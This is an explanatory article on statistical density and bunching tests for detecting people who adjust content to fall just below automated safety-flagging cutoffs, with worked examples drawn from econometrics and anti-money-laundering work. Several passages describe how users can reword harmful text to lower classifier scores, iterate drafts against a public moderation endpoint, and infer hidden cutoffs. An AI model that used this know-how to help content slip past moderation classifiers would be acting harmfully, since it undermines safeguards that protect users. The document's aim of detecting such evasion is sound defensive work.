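# Density tests for manipulation at automated safety-flagging cutoffs

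## Flagging scores, cutoffs and what sorting means

A density test for manipulation is a statistical check on whether people have changed a score to land on the better side of a cutoff. Economists developed it for rules that give or withhold something based on a single number, such as a scholarship for exam marks above a certain level or a training programme for earnings below one. When people know the cutoff and can change their own number, too many tend to land just on the better side and too few just on the worse side, and the test measures that imbalance.

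Online services now apply similar cutoff rules to text, images and accounts. A model scores each item for how likely it is to break a safety rule, and the service acts if the score reaches a cutoff. People who want to avoid that action have a reason to keep their scores just below the cutoff. But they can't choose the score a neural network gives a paragraph as directly as a worker can choose how many hours to work, so it is far from obvious that the economists' density test still works here.

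### From text to score to action

The models that produce these scores are misuse classifiers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built an early one. The company replaced the final layer of a small GPT language model with eight small networks, one for each category of unwanted content (hate, self-harm, violence and so on). Human annotators had labelled tens of thousands of sample texts with the categories they fell under, and OpenAI trained the model to match those labels as closely as possible. The trained model gives any new text eight scores between 0 and 1.

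Such a score depends on wording as well as meaning. An earlier version of the OpenAI model rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and Markov and colleagues acknowledged that their model performed poorly on typos and on inputs designed to fool it. A person can therefore lower a score by writing something less harmful or by rewording the same harmful content, and the score alone doesn't show which they did.

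Services choose the cutoff separately from the score. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a moderation model that scores content from 0 to 100 and flags an item x whenever its score r(x) is at least t. It sets t at 20 for a strict service, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, so a message that scores 45 gets through on the loose service but is flagged by the other two. A service with a small set of labelled examples can instead try every value of t and keep the one that performs best on them. With either method, a lower cutoff catches more violations but also flags more innocent content. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found many errors of both kinds, missed hate speech and wrongly flagged counter-speech. They recommend, among other things, that providers give customers better guidance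 on where to set the threshold.

When an item scores above the cutoff, the service may block it, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. A service may also use more than one cutoff, as Facebook has done for hiding comments and for deleting them. The consequence for the user changes abruptly at a cutoff, even when the difference in score is small. With a removal cutoff of 0.80, a post scoring 0.79 stays up and one scoring 0.81 is removed.

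### Why the items near the cutoff matter

That abruptness is useful to researchers. Suppose a service wants to know whether a flag makes people write more mildly afterwards. It can compare people whose posts scored 0.79 with people whose posts scored 0.81. The scores are nearly identical, but only the second group received a flag, so a difference in what the two groups do next is probably the effect of the flag. Comparing everyone who received a flag with everyone who did not would reveal little, because those groups wrote different things to begin with.

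Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, reduce it to a score, a cutoff and a treatment. The score is the "running variable": the quantity whose position relative to the cutoff decides what happens to a unit, where a unit may be a post, a request, an account or a person. Write X for the running variable, c for the cutoff and Y for the later outcome. The effect of the treatment at the cutoff is then

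(average Y as X approaches c from above) − (average Y as X approaches c from below).

This effect applies only at c, so the service cannot use it to predict what a flag would do to the author of a post that scored 0.30. It also depends on the assumption that units just above and just below the cutoff are alike in everything except the treatment.

People can break that assumption. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a scholarship with a known pass mark and an appeals procedure. If the more involved parents successfully appeal when their child falls a mark short, the students just above the line will have more involved parents than the students just below it. A later difference in grades could then come from the parents rather than the scholarship.

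The density test came out of this worry. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, explains it with two waiting rooms. A doctor randomly assigns heart patients to the rooms, planning to give a statin to those in room A and a placebo to those in room B. Some patients find out and move to room A. The doctor may not see them move, but room A will be crowded. McCrary proposed looking for similar crowding on one side of a cutoff, which requires data only on the running variable.

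In that literature, sorting is a problem because it spoils an estimate of something else, but the people who run a service that flags misuse may most want to know about the sorting itself.

### Density and sorting

In an invented example, there are 10,000 scored posts and the cutoff is 0.80. A histogram of the scores with bars 0.02 wide has 60 posts between 0.76 and 0.78, 57 between 0.78 and 0.80, 54 between 0.80 and 0.82, and 51 between 0.82 and 0.84. The bars get gradually shorter as the score rises, with no jump at the cutoff. The density at a given score is the height of this histogram when the bars are very narrow and the total area is scaled to 1. In the bar just below the cutoff, it is roughly 57/10,000 divided by 0.02, or 0.285.

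If users reword 20 posts that would have scored between 0.80 and 0.82 so that they score between 0.78 and 0.80 instead, the bar below the cutoff rises to 77 posts and the bar above it falls to 34. The total is unchanged, but the density now drops from about 0.385 to 0.17 at the cutoff.

Chance alone makes neighbouring bars uneven, so a visible step at the cutoff does not by itself show sorting. The simplest check treats each unit near the cutoff as a coin toss. Cattaneo and colleagues apply it to Turkish mayoral elections in 1994, where the running variable is an Islamic party's margin of victory and the cutoff is zero. Within two percentage points of zero, they count 47 defeats and 53 wins. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 62 percent of the time, so there is no sign of sorting. It would produce one at least as uneven as the invented split of 77 to 34 less than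 once in ten thousand tries.

McCrary defines sorting, or manipulation, by imagining the value each unit's running variable would have taken if the programme did not exist. The running variable is manipulated when its actual value differs from that one. For a flagging system, the imagined values form the counterfactual distribution, which is the distribution of scores that people's content would have received if nobody had adapted to the cutoff. Nobody can observe this distribution, so a density test assumes only that its density has no step at the cutoff. There is usually no reason to expect one, because nothing about human writing makes a score of 0.80 special before a rule makes it the cutoff.

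People want to be above the cutoff for a scholarship but below the cutoff for a flag. McCrary's illustration is also a case where people want to be below, a job training programme open only to those who earn no more than a set amount. Some workers who would have earned slightly too much go part-time to qualify, which leaves too many people just under the limit and too few just over. Someone who trims a prompt to escape a flag is doing much the same.

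Two limits of the likeness come from the classifier. The first is that the cutoff usually sits where there is little data. When Markov and colleagues drew random samples from OpenAI's traffic, annotators found nothing objectionable in 96.6 percent of them. Most scores from a decent classifier will therefore be close to zero, and a service needs a lot of traffic before the histogram bars on either side of a high cutoff hold enough posts to compare.

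The more serious limit is how much control people have over the score. McCrary separates complete manipulation, where a person fully controls the running variable, from partial manipulation, where the person can influence it but chance also affects it. An employer who wants to stay under a legal limit of fifteen employees can hire exactly fourteen, but a student who studies harder can't choose a grade average to the second decimal. Someone rewording a message to change a classifier's score seems more like the student, at least until they can see the score.

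### What the scored party learns

McCrary expects manipulation to matter when people know the rule, care about the result and have time to adjust. Of these conditions, knowledge varies most between flagging systems. Some people can see their score, some can see only whether they were flagged, and some can see neither.

Developers can see the scores that OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service, gives to the text or images they send. For each input, the current model returns a score between 0 and 1 in thirteen categories, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and an overall flag that is positive if any category is flagged. In a worked example in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The other eleven scores are all below 0.003. A developer who forwards users' posts sees these results, and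 the users generally do not. But anyone with a developer account can run a draft through the endpoint, reword it and run it again before posting it somewhere that relies on the same model.

The cutoffs behind the flags are not public. OpenAI doesn't give them in the guide, among the returned fields listed in its *Moderations* reference, or in its June fact sheet, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). In a thread on the company's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer reports an image that was flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35, and another replies that the cutoffs "are not provided, are not 0.50". This is hearsay from customers, but such reports can help estimate the cutoffs. If OpenAI changed nothing between that image and the war film, the cutoff for violence is at or below 0.35 and the cutoff for graphic violence is above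 0.37. With enough examples, anyone could narrow those ranges.

The textbook design has one running variable and one cutoff, but an analyst here has thirteen running variables, each possibly with its own cutoff. A histogram of the highest score per post would mix them and could blur a real step in one category. Developers may also ignore OpenAI's flags and apply their own cutoffs to the scores. OpenAI encourages something like this, advising them to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. A user who knows a draft's exact score may therefore still have to guess the cutoff.

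A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual rate of violations, so that about 80 percent of items scoring 0.8 are violations. OpenAI's older documentation, which a user quotes in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". When OpenAI launched the current model, it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores now represented the probability of a violation more accurately and would be much more consistent across future models. In its present guide, OpenAI describes a score more loosely, as the model's confidence, and tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

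Poor calibration need not distort a density test. If a provider stretches the scale smoothly and moves the cutoff along with it, the densities just below and just above the cutoff change by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. A new model, however, reorders the items, and a text that its author had tuned to 0.79 may now score 0.60 or 0.90. An analyst who pools scores from before and after the change, or rescores old posts with the new model, can therefore miss a real pile-up. This can be hard to avoid with Perspective API, Google's public service for scoring toxic comments, because Google updated the model periodically without version numbers or notice (Hartmann 2026). *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the service's closure for the end of December 2026.

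Most people probably see only the flag, not the score. Discourse, which makes software for online forums, documents a plugin that sends posts to Perspective and flags those above a toxicity threshold that the forum's administrator can adjust. A poster may find out that a post was flagged without learning its score. By trying repeatedly, the poster can learn which wordings pass, but not by how much. Still, someone who makes small edits and stops at the first version that passes may well end up just below the threshold without knowing that posts are scored.

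Other people learn nothing, or learn too late to adjust. A service can score accounts silently and act weeks later. OpenAI, for example, monitors its developers' traffic for abuse and can cut off a whole organisation. People who suspect they are being watched may become more careful, and their scores may fall. But they don't know which score to stay below, and a general fall in scores need not create a jump in the density at any particular value.

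Adapting to a cutoff is therefore different from producing a step in the density of scores, and a density test detects only the step. Whether the test detects adaptation depends on how precisely people can control their scores, how much they know about the cutoff, and how large a step must be for the test to distinguish it from noise.

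## How a density test works, step by step

McCrary's test estimates the step in the density at the cutoff and compares it with the steps that chance tends to produce. Before this test, economists mostly compared histogram bars by eye or drew one smooth curve across the cutoff, which blurs the step. Smoothing each side separately with the usual method gives a density estimate that is far too low at the cutoff, because half of the averaging window is empty there, so McCrary used a smoother that works at the edge of the data.

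### From raw scores to a log density jump

Suppose a service has scored 100,000 posts and removes those at 0.80 or above. The analyst first sorts the scores into narrow bins, with 0.80 as the boundary between two of them. A score of exactly 0.80 goes into the upper bin, because the service removes that post. If the bins are 0.001 wide and the bin just below the cutoff holds 60 posts, its height is 60 divided by (100,000 × 0.001), or 0.60. The analyst keeps empty bins, with a height of zero, because dropping them would make the density look higher than it is where scores are sparse.

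The analyst then fits a straight line to the bin heights on each side of the cutoff. Each fit uses only bins within a distance h of the cutoff, called the bandwidth, and gives nearer bins more weight. Statisticians call this local linear regression. In McCrary's version, the weight falls from 1 at the cutoff to 0.5 half a bandwidth away and 0 a full bandwidth away. The line below the cutoff reaches it at height f−, and the line above reaches it at height f+. If the density falls steadily through the cutoff, both lines slope downwards and meet there, so the fit doesn't produce a false step.

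The log density jump is the difference between the logarithms of the two heights:

θ = ln f+ − ln f−.

A θ of zero means the density has no step at the cutoff. A small θ is close to a proportional difference, so −0.10 means the density just above the cutoff is about 10 percent lower than just below it. If people are avoiding a flag, θ should be negative.

An estimate of θ is never exactly zero, even when nobody has sorted, so the analyst needs its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces. With n units in the whole sample, McCrary derives

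standard error = √[ (1/(nh)) × (24/5) × (1/f+ + 1/f−) ].

The standard error shrinks with more units or a wider bandwidth and grows when the density on either side is low. The factor 24/5 comes from the line-fitting. If t is a unit's distance from the cutoff as a fraction of the bandwidth, the fitted height at the cutoff is a weighted count of units, each with weight 6(1 − t)(1 − 2t). The weight is 6 at the cutoff, falls to zero halfway across the window and is slightly negative beyond that. The integral of its square from 0 to 1 is 24/5. For a plain histogram bar of width h the factor would be 1, so allowing for a slope makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as simple counting would in the same window.

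Finally, the analyst divides θ by its standard error. If the density has no jump at the cutoff, this ratio approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

For the 100,000 posts, take a bandwidth of 0.05 and fitted heights of 0.60 just below the cutoff and 0.50 just above it. Then:

- θ = ln(0.50) − ln(0.60) = −0.18.
- nh = 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000, and 1/0.50 + 1/0.60 = 3.67.
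- The standard error is √(4.8 × 3.67 / 5,000) = 0.059.
- The ratio is −0.182 / 0.059, or about −3.1.

If the density were continuous, a ratio at least that far from zero would occur in about two of every thousand samples, so the analyst rejects continuity. The size of the step is much less certain than its existence. The 95 percent confidence interval for θ runs from about −0.30 to −0.07, which corresponds to a density 6 to 26 percent lower just above the cutoff than just below it.

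Two conditions behind the formula can fail when the scores come from a classifier. McCrary assumes a random sample, in which each unit's score is independent of the others. If one spammer posts the same text five hundred times, those scores aren't independent, and treating them as if they were makes the standard error too small. The window must also fit inside the range of the scores. With a cutoff of 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1, any bandwidth above 0.03 takes in bins where no score can fall, and these tilt the upper line downwards.

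### What the bandwidth trades off

The bandwidth affects the estimate a great deal, but the bin width hardly matters as long as the bandwidth is more than about ten times as wide. A wider bandwidth includes more units, which makes the estimate steadier, but a straight line fits a curved density worse over a longer stretch. In McCrary's derivation, halving the bandwidth raises the standard error by about 41 percent and cuts the error from curvature to a quarter.

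McCrary checked this on simulated data with no step. In 1,000 samples of 50,000 units drawn from a bell curve, halving the automatic bandwidth cut the average error in θ from −0.0064 to −0.0018 but raised the spread of the estimates from 0.035 to 0.051. With either bandwidth, a test designed to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate had a rate of about 6 percent. With samples of only 1,000 units, the rate was 4 to 7 percent, but the estimates were so noisy (a spread of 0.18 to 0.26) that the test could miss a fairly large real step.

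Those simulations concern a density without sorting. When people do sort, they may move only a little way across the cutoff, and then the bandwidth also determines how much of the pile-up the test picks up. The previous section's invented example, in which users reworded 20 of 10,000 posts to bring them from just above 0.80 to just below it, shows the effect. If those posts came evenly from the 0.02 above the cutoff and landed evenly in the 0.02 below it, the true θ is −0.75, and McCrary's weights give these results on average:

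| Bandwidth | Estimated θ | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.75 | 0.45 | −1.7 |
| 0.05 | −0.94 | 0.29 | −3.2 |
| 0.10 | −0.65 | 0.20 | −3.3 |
| 0.20 | −0.37 | 0.13 | −2.8 |

With the narrowest bandwidth, the estimate is right on average but too noisy to count as evidence. At 0.05 it is too high, because the extra posts all lie in the part of the window nearest the cutoff and tilt the fitted line up towards them. At 0.20 the line mostly follows posts that nobody moved, so the estimate misses half of the step. Using the same posts, an analyst who tried only 0.02 would report no significant sorting, while one who tried 0.10 would report strong evidence of it.

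McCrary gives an automatic rule for choosing the bandwidth, h. The analyst fits a fourth-degree polynomial to the histogram on each side of the cutoff, uses its curvature to estimate a suitable bandwidth for that side, and averages the two. McCrary recommends this rule only as a guide, and prefers that the analyst look at the histogram with several smoothed curves drawn over it, choose h by eye, and report how far the choice departs from the automatic one. This is sensible advice for an honest researcher, but it also gives a researcher who wants a particular result a lot of freedom to choose h to get it. A provider testing its own flagging system could prevent this by fixing h before looking at the data.

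### House elections and roll-call votes

McCrary tried the test on one setting where sorting seemed unlikely and one where it seemed almost certain. For the first, McCrary used popular elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990. The running variable was the Democratic candidate's share of the vote minus the strongest opponent's share, so the Democrat won if it was above zero. Thousands of voters casting secret ballots can't easily arrange for their candidate to win by a handful of votes. In 16,917 elections, McCrary estimated θ at −0.060 with a standard error of 0.108, a ratio of about −0.6.

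That result is consistent with both no sorting and quite a lot of it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a density 24 percent lower just above zero than just below it to a density 16 percent higher. Such imprecision is common. Fitzgerald (2024) re-examined 45 density jumps from published studies and could not rule out an upward jump of 50 percent in over 44 percent of them.

The other setting was roll-call votes in the House from 1857 to 2004, with the percentage voting yes as the running variable and 50 percent as the cutoff. House members know one another, work together for years and can see how everyone voted, so they can trade votes and check that the other side kept its promise. Party leaders also tend to bring a bill to the floor when they expect it to pass narrowly. From 35,052 votes, McCrary estimated θ at 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079, a ratio of 6.6. The density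 just above 50 percent was therefore about 1.7 times the density just below it.

The imbalance was even larger in the raw histogram, where bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two. The smoothed estimate is smaller because it draws on votes further from the cutoff, as in the table above. Both figures combine the effects of members changing their votes and leaders holding back bills that would have lost, and the density cannot separate the two.

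McCrary overrode the automatic bandwidth in both applications, using 0.02 instead of 0.13 for the elections and 0.03 instead of 0.114 for the roll calls. By the formula, the narrower bandwidth made the standard error for the elections about two and a half times larger. The histograms give a reason for the choice, since the automatic curve was too smooth at the peak of the election data, but both reductions are large.

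McCrary adds another condition, that people sort in only one direction. For example, teachers grading an exam that decides who goes to summer school might lower the marks of some students who just passed and would benefit from summer school, and raise the marks of an equal number who just failed and would be harmed by it. Many marks would be false, but the density would have no step at the cutoff because the two movements cancel.

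The House elections may be a real example of this. Jason Snyder reported in 2005 that incumbents had won a disproportionate share of the very close House races between 1926 and 1992. Incumbents belong to both parties, so an advantage for them pushes some Democratic margins above zero and others below it. The density of Democratic margins could therefore look smooth even if incumbents were winning more than their share.

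Flagging systems meet the condition more easily, since hardly anyone wants to be flagged. They are closer to McCrary's simulated job training programme, where workers went part-time to qualify only if they expected the training to be worth more to them than the lost pay. Similarly, the users who reword a post to avoid a flag are probably those who care most about being flagged.

### Estimating the density without bins

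McCrary's procedure requires two choices, a bin width and a bandwidth. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2019), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, eliminated the bins by starting from the cumulative share, the proportion of units that score at or below a given value. Computing it requires no such choices. If 95.0 percent of posts score at most 0.79 and 95.6 percent score at most 0.80, the cumulative share rises by 0.006 over a distance of 0.01. The density is the slope of that rise, 0.60.

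The analyst fits a smooth curve, normally a quadratic, to the cumulative share on each side of the cutoff, takes the slope of each curve at the cutoff, and rescales it by the proportion of units on that side. The test statistic is the difference between the two rescaled slopes, divided by the standard error of that difference. Unlike McCrary's test, this one compares the densities rather than their logarithms, but the null hypothesis is the same.

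The test still requires a bandwidth, and curvature in the density still causes error. McCrary reduces that error by using a smaller bandwidth than the one that gives the most accurate estimate, and hopes that the remaining error is negligible. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma instead estimate the error, subtract it and allow for the extra uncertainty in the standard error. They also choose the bandwidth by formula, which leaves less to the researcher's judgment.

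*Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018), a software article, adds a version of the test with more power to detect a step. This version assumes that the density has the same slope and curvature on both sides of the cutoff and differs only in height. With a quadratic fit, this leaves four quantities to estimate instead of six, so the same data give more precise estimates. The assumption is plausible if the pile-up below the cutoff is a mirror image of the gap above it. It would fail if users overshot, for example by rewording a post so that its score fell from 0.81 to 0.60. An analyst who doesn't know how users adapt therefore has little basis for choosing this version.

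### Counting the units nearest the cutoff

All of these estimates depend on the density being smooth on each side of the cutoff. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (Bugni and Canay, 2018) proposes a test that needs much weaker conditions because it doesn't estimate a density. The test takes the q units whose scores are closest to the cutoff, on either side, and counts how many are above it. If the density is continuous there, each of those units is about equally likely to be on either side, and the count behaves like the number of heads in q tosses of a fair coin.

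Suppose q = 400, with 230 of those posts scoring below the cutoff and 170 at or above it. A fair coin tossed 400 times gives 200 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √400 / 2 = 10. The split is therefore 3 standard deviations from even, and a fair coin would produce one at least this uneven about three times in a thousand. A test at the 5 percent level needs a q of at least 6, because five tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen, or about 6 percent of the time.

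If the density has a step at the cutoff, the chance that a nearby unit falls above it is f+ / (f− + f+). For the densities of 0.60 and 0.50 in the worked example, this is 0.45, so 400 posts would split about 218 to 182 on average, only 1.8 standard deviations from even. McCrary's test gave a ratio of −3.1 with the same densities because it used roughly 5,500 posts within 0.05 of the cutoff, whereas the 400 nearest posts would all lie within about 0.004. Counting therefore works better than McCrary's test when a pile-up is squeezed tightly against the cutoff, but worse when it is spread over several hundredths.

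The count resembles the coin-toss check on the Turkish elections in the previous section, except that the analyst fixes the number of units, q, instead of the width of the window. Bugni and Canay give a rule for choosing q. Under this rule, q grows with the square root of the sample size. It is smaller where the density is thin, because the nearest units are then far away, and where the density is steep, because one side then fills faster than the other even without sorting. Analysts cannot estimate from the data how steep the density might be right at the cutoff, so the rule uses the steepness of a bell curve. Bugni and Canay calculate that if the true steepness is three times as large, a 5 percent test on 5,000 units raises false alarms about 6.4 percent of the time.

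They also compared their test with the other two on simulated data, first without sorting and then with it. To simulate sorting, they took units within 0.1 above the cutoff and moved some of them to the mirror-image position below it. They moved 20 percent of the units right at the cutoff and a smaller share of those further away. The table gives the percentage of samples of 5,000 units in which each test rejected continuity. The first figure in each cell is the result without sorting, which should be 10, and the second is the result with sorting, which should be as high as possible.

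| Shape of the density | Counting nearest units | Smoothing binned data | Smoothing the cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, cutoff at the mean | 10, then 64 | 9, then 50 | 9, then 33 |
| Bell curve, cutoff two standard deviations above the mean | 10, then 21 | 12, then 16 | 10, then 13 |
| House election margins | 9, then 70 | 13, then 90 | 13, then 65 |
| Taxable incomes with a narrow spike beside the cutoff | 17, then 74 | 100, then 100 | 94, then 98 |

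No test was best in every case. McCrary's was the most powerful on the election margins. On the incomes, whose density is continuous but has a narrow spike just below the cutoff, it raised a false alarm in every sample, and the cumulative method did little better. However, the simulation used McCrary's automatic bandwidth, which covered more than half of the data, and anyone looking at the histogram would have chosen a narrower one. More data alone does not fix this kind of error. In samples of a million, at least one of the smoothing tests still rejected too often for three of the shapes, including the incomes and the elections, while the counting test raised false alarms at exactly the intended rate for every shape.

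The bell curve with a high cutoff is the case closest to a misuse classifier, because only about 2 percent of units lie above the cutoff and the density falls steeply through it. All three tests did badly in this case. The counting test rejected continuity about twice as often with sorting as without, but still missed the sorting in nearly four out of five samples. The two smoothing tests rejected only slightly more often with sorting than without. A careless choice of q also does the most harm in this case. In samples of 1,000, only about 20 units lay above the cutoff, so most of the nearest 75 came from below it, and the test with q = 75 rejected continuity in 99.8 percent of samples that contained no sorting. The rule for q gave a value of about 8 instead, and the false alarm rate was 8 percent.

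Bugni and Canay applied their test to a set of 6,559 House elections. Their rule selected the 138 closest, of which Democrats had won 73. Tossing a fair coin 138 times would give a split at least that uneven 55 percent of the time, so Bugni and Canay found no sign of sorting. McCrary had also found none in the longer series.

### Scores that take only a few values

A classifier may give whole-number scores from 0 to 100, or a service may log its scores to two decimals. No posts then score between 0.79 and 0.80, so an analyst can't measure the density arbitrarily close to the cutoff. A smoothing test must extrapolate across the gap, and in a large enough sample it can detect a step where the distribution only bends. The rdpackages software for the cumulative method, *rddensity*, includes adjustments for repeated values. *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections* (Frandsen, 2017) presents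 a separate test for this problem.

Frandsen's code, *R/rddisttest.R* (2020), compares the number of units at the cutoff value with the numbers at the values on either side. If the three counts would lie on a straight line without sorting, the middle one should be a third of the total. Suppose there are 610 posts at 0.79, 490 at the cutoff of 0.80 and 550 at 0.81. A third of the total is 550, and 490 is 3.1 standard deviations below that. Chance would produce a gap this large in about two of every thousand samples.

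Real distributions bend, so the analyst also sets a number K for how much bending to allow. With K = 0.1, the expected count at the cutoff may differ from the average of its neighbours by up to 10 percent in either direction. In the example, 490 is then only 1.2 standard deviations below the lowest count that bending could explain, so the test no longer finds evidence of sorting. The analyst can't determine the right K from the three counts, but might be able to from scores recorded before users knew about the cutoff, if the classifier has not changed since. The test can also miss sorting when the counts lie on a straight line. It accepts counts of 650, 500 and 350, for example, because it allows any straight-line fall, however steep.

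Frandsen applied the test to elections in which American workers vote on whether to have a union. The vote tallies showed manipulation in favour of employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees these elections, and in favour of unions at other times. If an analyst had pooled all the years, much of the manipulation in one direction could have cancelled out the manipulation in the other, as with the teachers who move marks both ways.

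In July 2026, Cerqueti and Ventura proposed a different test in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*. Benford's law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring collections of numbers, such as city populations. The digit j comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/j), so about 30 percent of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent start with 9. Auditors look for departures from this pattern because people who invent figures tend to use the digits too evenly.

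Digit tests based on Benford's law are poorly suited to classifier scores. The law tends to fail for small datasets and for quantities confined to a fixed range, and classifier scores always fall between 0 and 1. The problem is worse for the scores that matter most, because almost all scores near a cutoff of 0.80 have a first digit of 7 or 8.

Cerqueti and Ventura avoid this difficulty by using only Benford's nine percentages, not the digits. They mark off the nearest 30.1 percent of the units in a window above the cutoff, then the next 17.6 percent, and so on through nine slices, and they do the same below the cutoff. If the distribution is symmetric around the cutoff, corresponding slices on the two sides have equal widths. One version of the test compares these widths. Another copies the slice boundaries from one side to the other, calculates the share of units in each copied slice, and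 averages the gaps between those shares and Benford's percentages. An average gap above 0.006, a threshold from forensic accounting, counts as asymmetry.

Scores between 0 and 1 can meet the conditions for this if there are enough units and enough distinct values. But any other nine percentages would divide up the scores just as well, so the law's record in catching fraud is little reason to trust the test. The larger problem is that the test detects asymmetry, while sorting produces a step. A density that falls smoothly through the cutoff is asymmetric but has no step. The 10,000 invented posts have such a density before anyone rewords them. With a window of 0.1 on each side, copying the upper boundaries to the lower side gives an average gap of about 0.015, two and a half times the threshold, even though nobody has sorted.

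The published applications seem open to the same objection. Cerqueti and Ventura chose two datasets in which earlier density tests had found no step: Turkish mayoral elections and a Colombian scheme that gives financial aid to students whose household wealth index falls below a limit. Families in the Colombian scheme, like users facing a flag, want to be under the cutoff. The new test pointed to asymmetry in both datasets, with average gaps between 0.015 and 0.050. Cerqueti and Ventura take this as a sign that their test is more cautious. But the Islamic party lost most of the Turkish contests, usually by a wide margin, and a density that simply declines towards its rarer victories could produce the same result.

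Cerqueti and Ventura simulated a perfectly symmetric bell curve, chose a lopsided window around its centre, and confirmed that the test detected the asymmetry in 95.3 percent of 1,000 repetitions. No unit in the simulation moves across a cutoff, so it doesn't show how often the test would detect real sorting. It is also still unknown how often the test would wrongly flag a smoothly sloping distribution. Cerqueti and Ventura acknowledge that the critical values need more work too, since the average gap depends on the sample size.

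## Bunching estimates and the test of secret bank alert thresholds

A density test measures the jump in density at the cutoff, but not how many people changed their scores. Bunching methods estimate that number. The analyst sets aside a window around the cutoff, fits a smooth curve to the histogram outside it, and extends the curve across the window to estimate the distribution without manipulation. The gap between the curve and the actual bars is the estimated number of people who moved.

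In the invented example of 10,000 posts, the four bars around the cutoff hold 60, 77, 34 and 51 posts after some users have reworded theirs. A straight line through the two outer bars predicts 57 and 54 for the two inner ones. The bar just below the cutoff has 20 posts too many and the bar just above it has 20 too few, so the estimate is that 20 posts moved. This is correct because the density before the rewording follows a straight line in this example. Unlike a density test, a bunching estimate depends on the shape of the counterfactual distribution across the whole window.

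### From tax brackets to a count of movers

Economists developed these methods to study taxes. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, traces them to three studies. In 2010, Emmanuel Saez examined kinks, which are incomes above which each further dollar is taxed at a higher rate. Some people who would otherwise have earned slightly more stop at the kink. If B is the share of taxpayers who do so, f₀ the counterfactual density, c the kink and Δ the furthest distance from which people come down to it, then

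B = the area under f₀ between c and c + Δ.

If f₀ is nearly flat there, Δ is about B / f₀(c). Saez used this distance to estimate how strongly people respond to tax rates. In 2011, Raj Chetty and co-authors fitted a polynomial to the histogram of Danish incomes, leaving out the bins near the kink, which became the usual way to estimate f₀. In 2013, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied notches, where the total tax bill jumps and a person can take home less by earning more. They used the shortage of people just above the notch as well as the bunching below it. A flag resembles a notch because the consequence jumps at the cutoff.

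Nershi (2020), in *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?*, applied the Chetty method to a threshold that people were trying to avoid. Cryptocurrency exchanges had to check a customer's identity for trades of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Nershi sorted 34 days of trades into 10-dollar bins and fitted a third-degree polynomial that left out the 100 dollars below the threshold. In that range, there were nearly six times as many Bitcoin-to-dollar trades as the curve predicted. The same calculation showed no excess at 700 and 1,300 dollars, where no rule set a threshold.

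One British exchange provided a further check because it applied the 1,000-euro limit to every currency. Its dollar trades bunched around 1,115 dollars, just under 1,000 euros at the time, while its trades between two cryptocurrencies, which needed no identity check, did not. A general preference for round numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the bunching. Sorting was easy here because customers knew the rule and could choose the amount to the cent.

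### The search for smurfs

Banks also have thresholds that they keep secret from customers. When a transaction reaches a certain size, their software raises an alert, which an employee reviews. A criminal who learned the threshold, perhaps from a corrupt employee, could split a large payment into smaller ones below it, which is known as smurfing. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, tested for this at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients where Jensen worked. Their study is the closest parallel to a flagging system with a hidden cutoff.

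They began by taking logarithms. For an amount t and a threshold T,

z = ln t − ln T,

so the threshold lies at zero and a payment of half the threshold at −0.69. Amounts of money are very skewed, but their logarithms at this bank roughly followed a bell curve. Jensen and colleagues discarded the largest and smallest 0.1 percent of transactions and sorted the rest into bins of equal width, using a standard formula for the number of bins.

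For 50,000 transactions with the reported spread, the formula gives about 17 bins, each about 0.7 wide on a logarithmic scale, so the top of each bin is about double the bottom. If the threshold were 10,000 kroner, the bin just below it would run from 5,000 to 10,000, and the test would treat payments of 5,100 and 9,900 alike. It can therefore pick up smurfing spread widely below the threshold, but it can't use the most telling sign, a cluster of payments just below the threshold.

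Next, they fitted a polynomial to the share of transactions in each bin, nᵢ, as a function of the bin's midpoint, μᵢ:

nᵢ = β₀ + β₁μᵢ + … + βₚμᵢᵖ.

The fit left out one bin below the threshold and one, two or three bins above it. The degree p was half the number of bins, so with 17 bins the curve has nine or ten coefficients and only about 15 bins to determine them. The test statistic, ζ (zeta), adds the excess below the threshold to the shortage above it:

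ζ = sum of (actual − predicted share) below + sum of (predicted − actual share) above.

In the 10,000-post example, ζ would be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 percent, although only 0.2 percent of the posts moved. Smurfing adds even more to ζ, because each large payment becomes at least two small ones.

To allow for chance, Jensen and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 repetitions. Each time, they drew a new sample of the same size from the transactions, with replacement, then refitted the polynomial and recalculated ζ. Their lower confidence limit was the value that 95 percent of these results exceeded. A limit above zero counts as evidence of smurfing.

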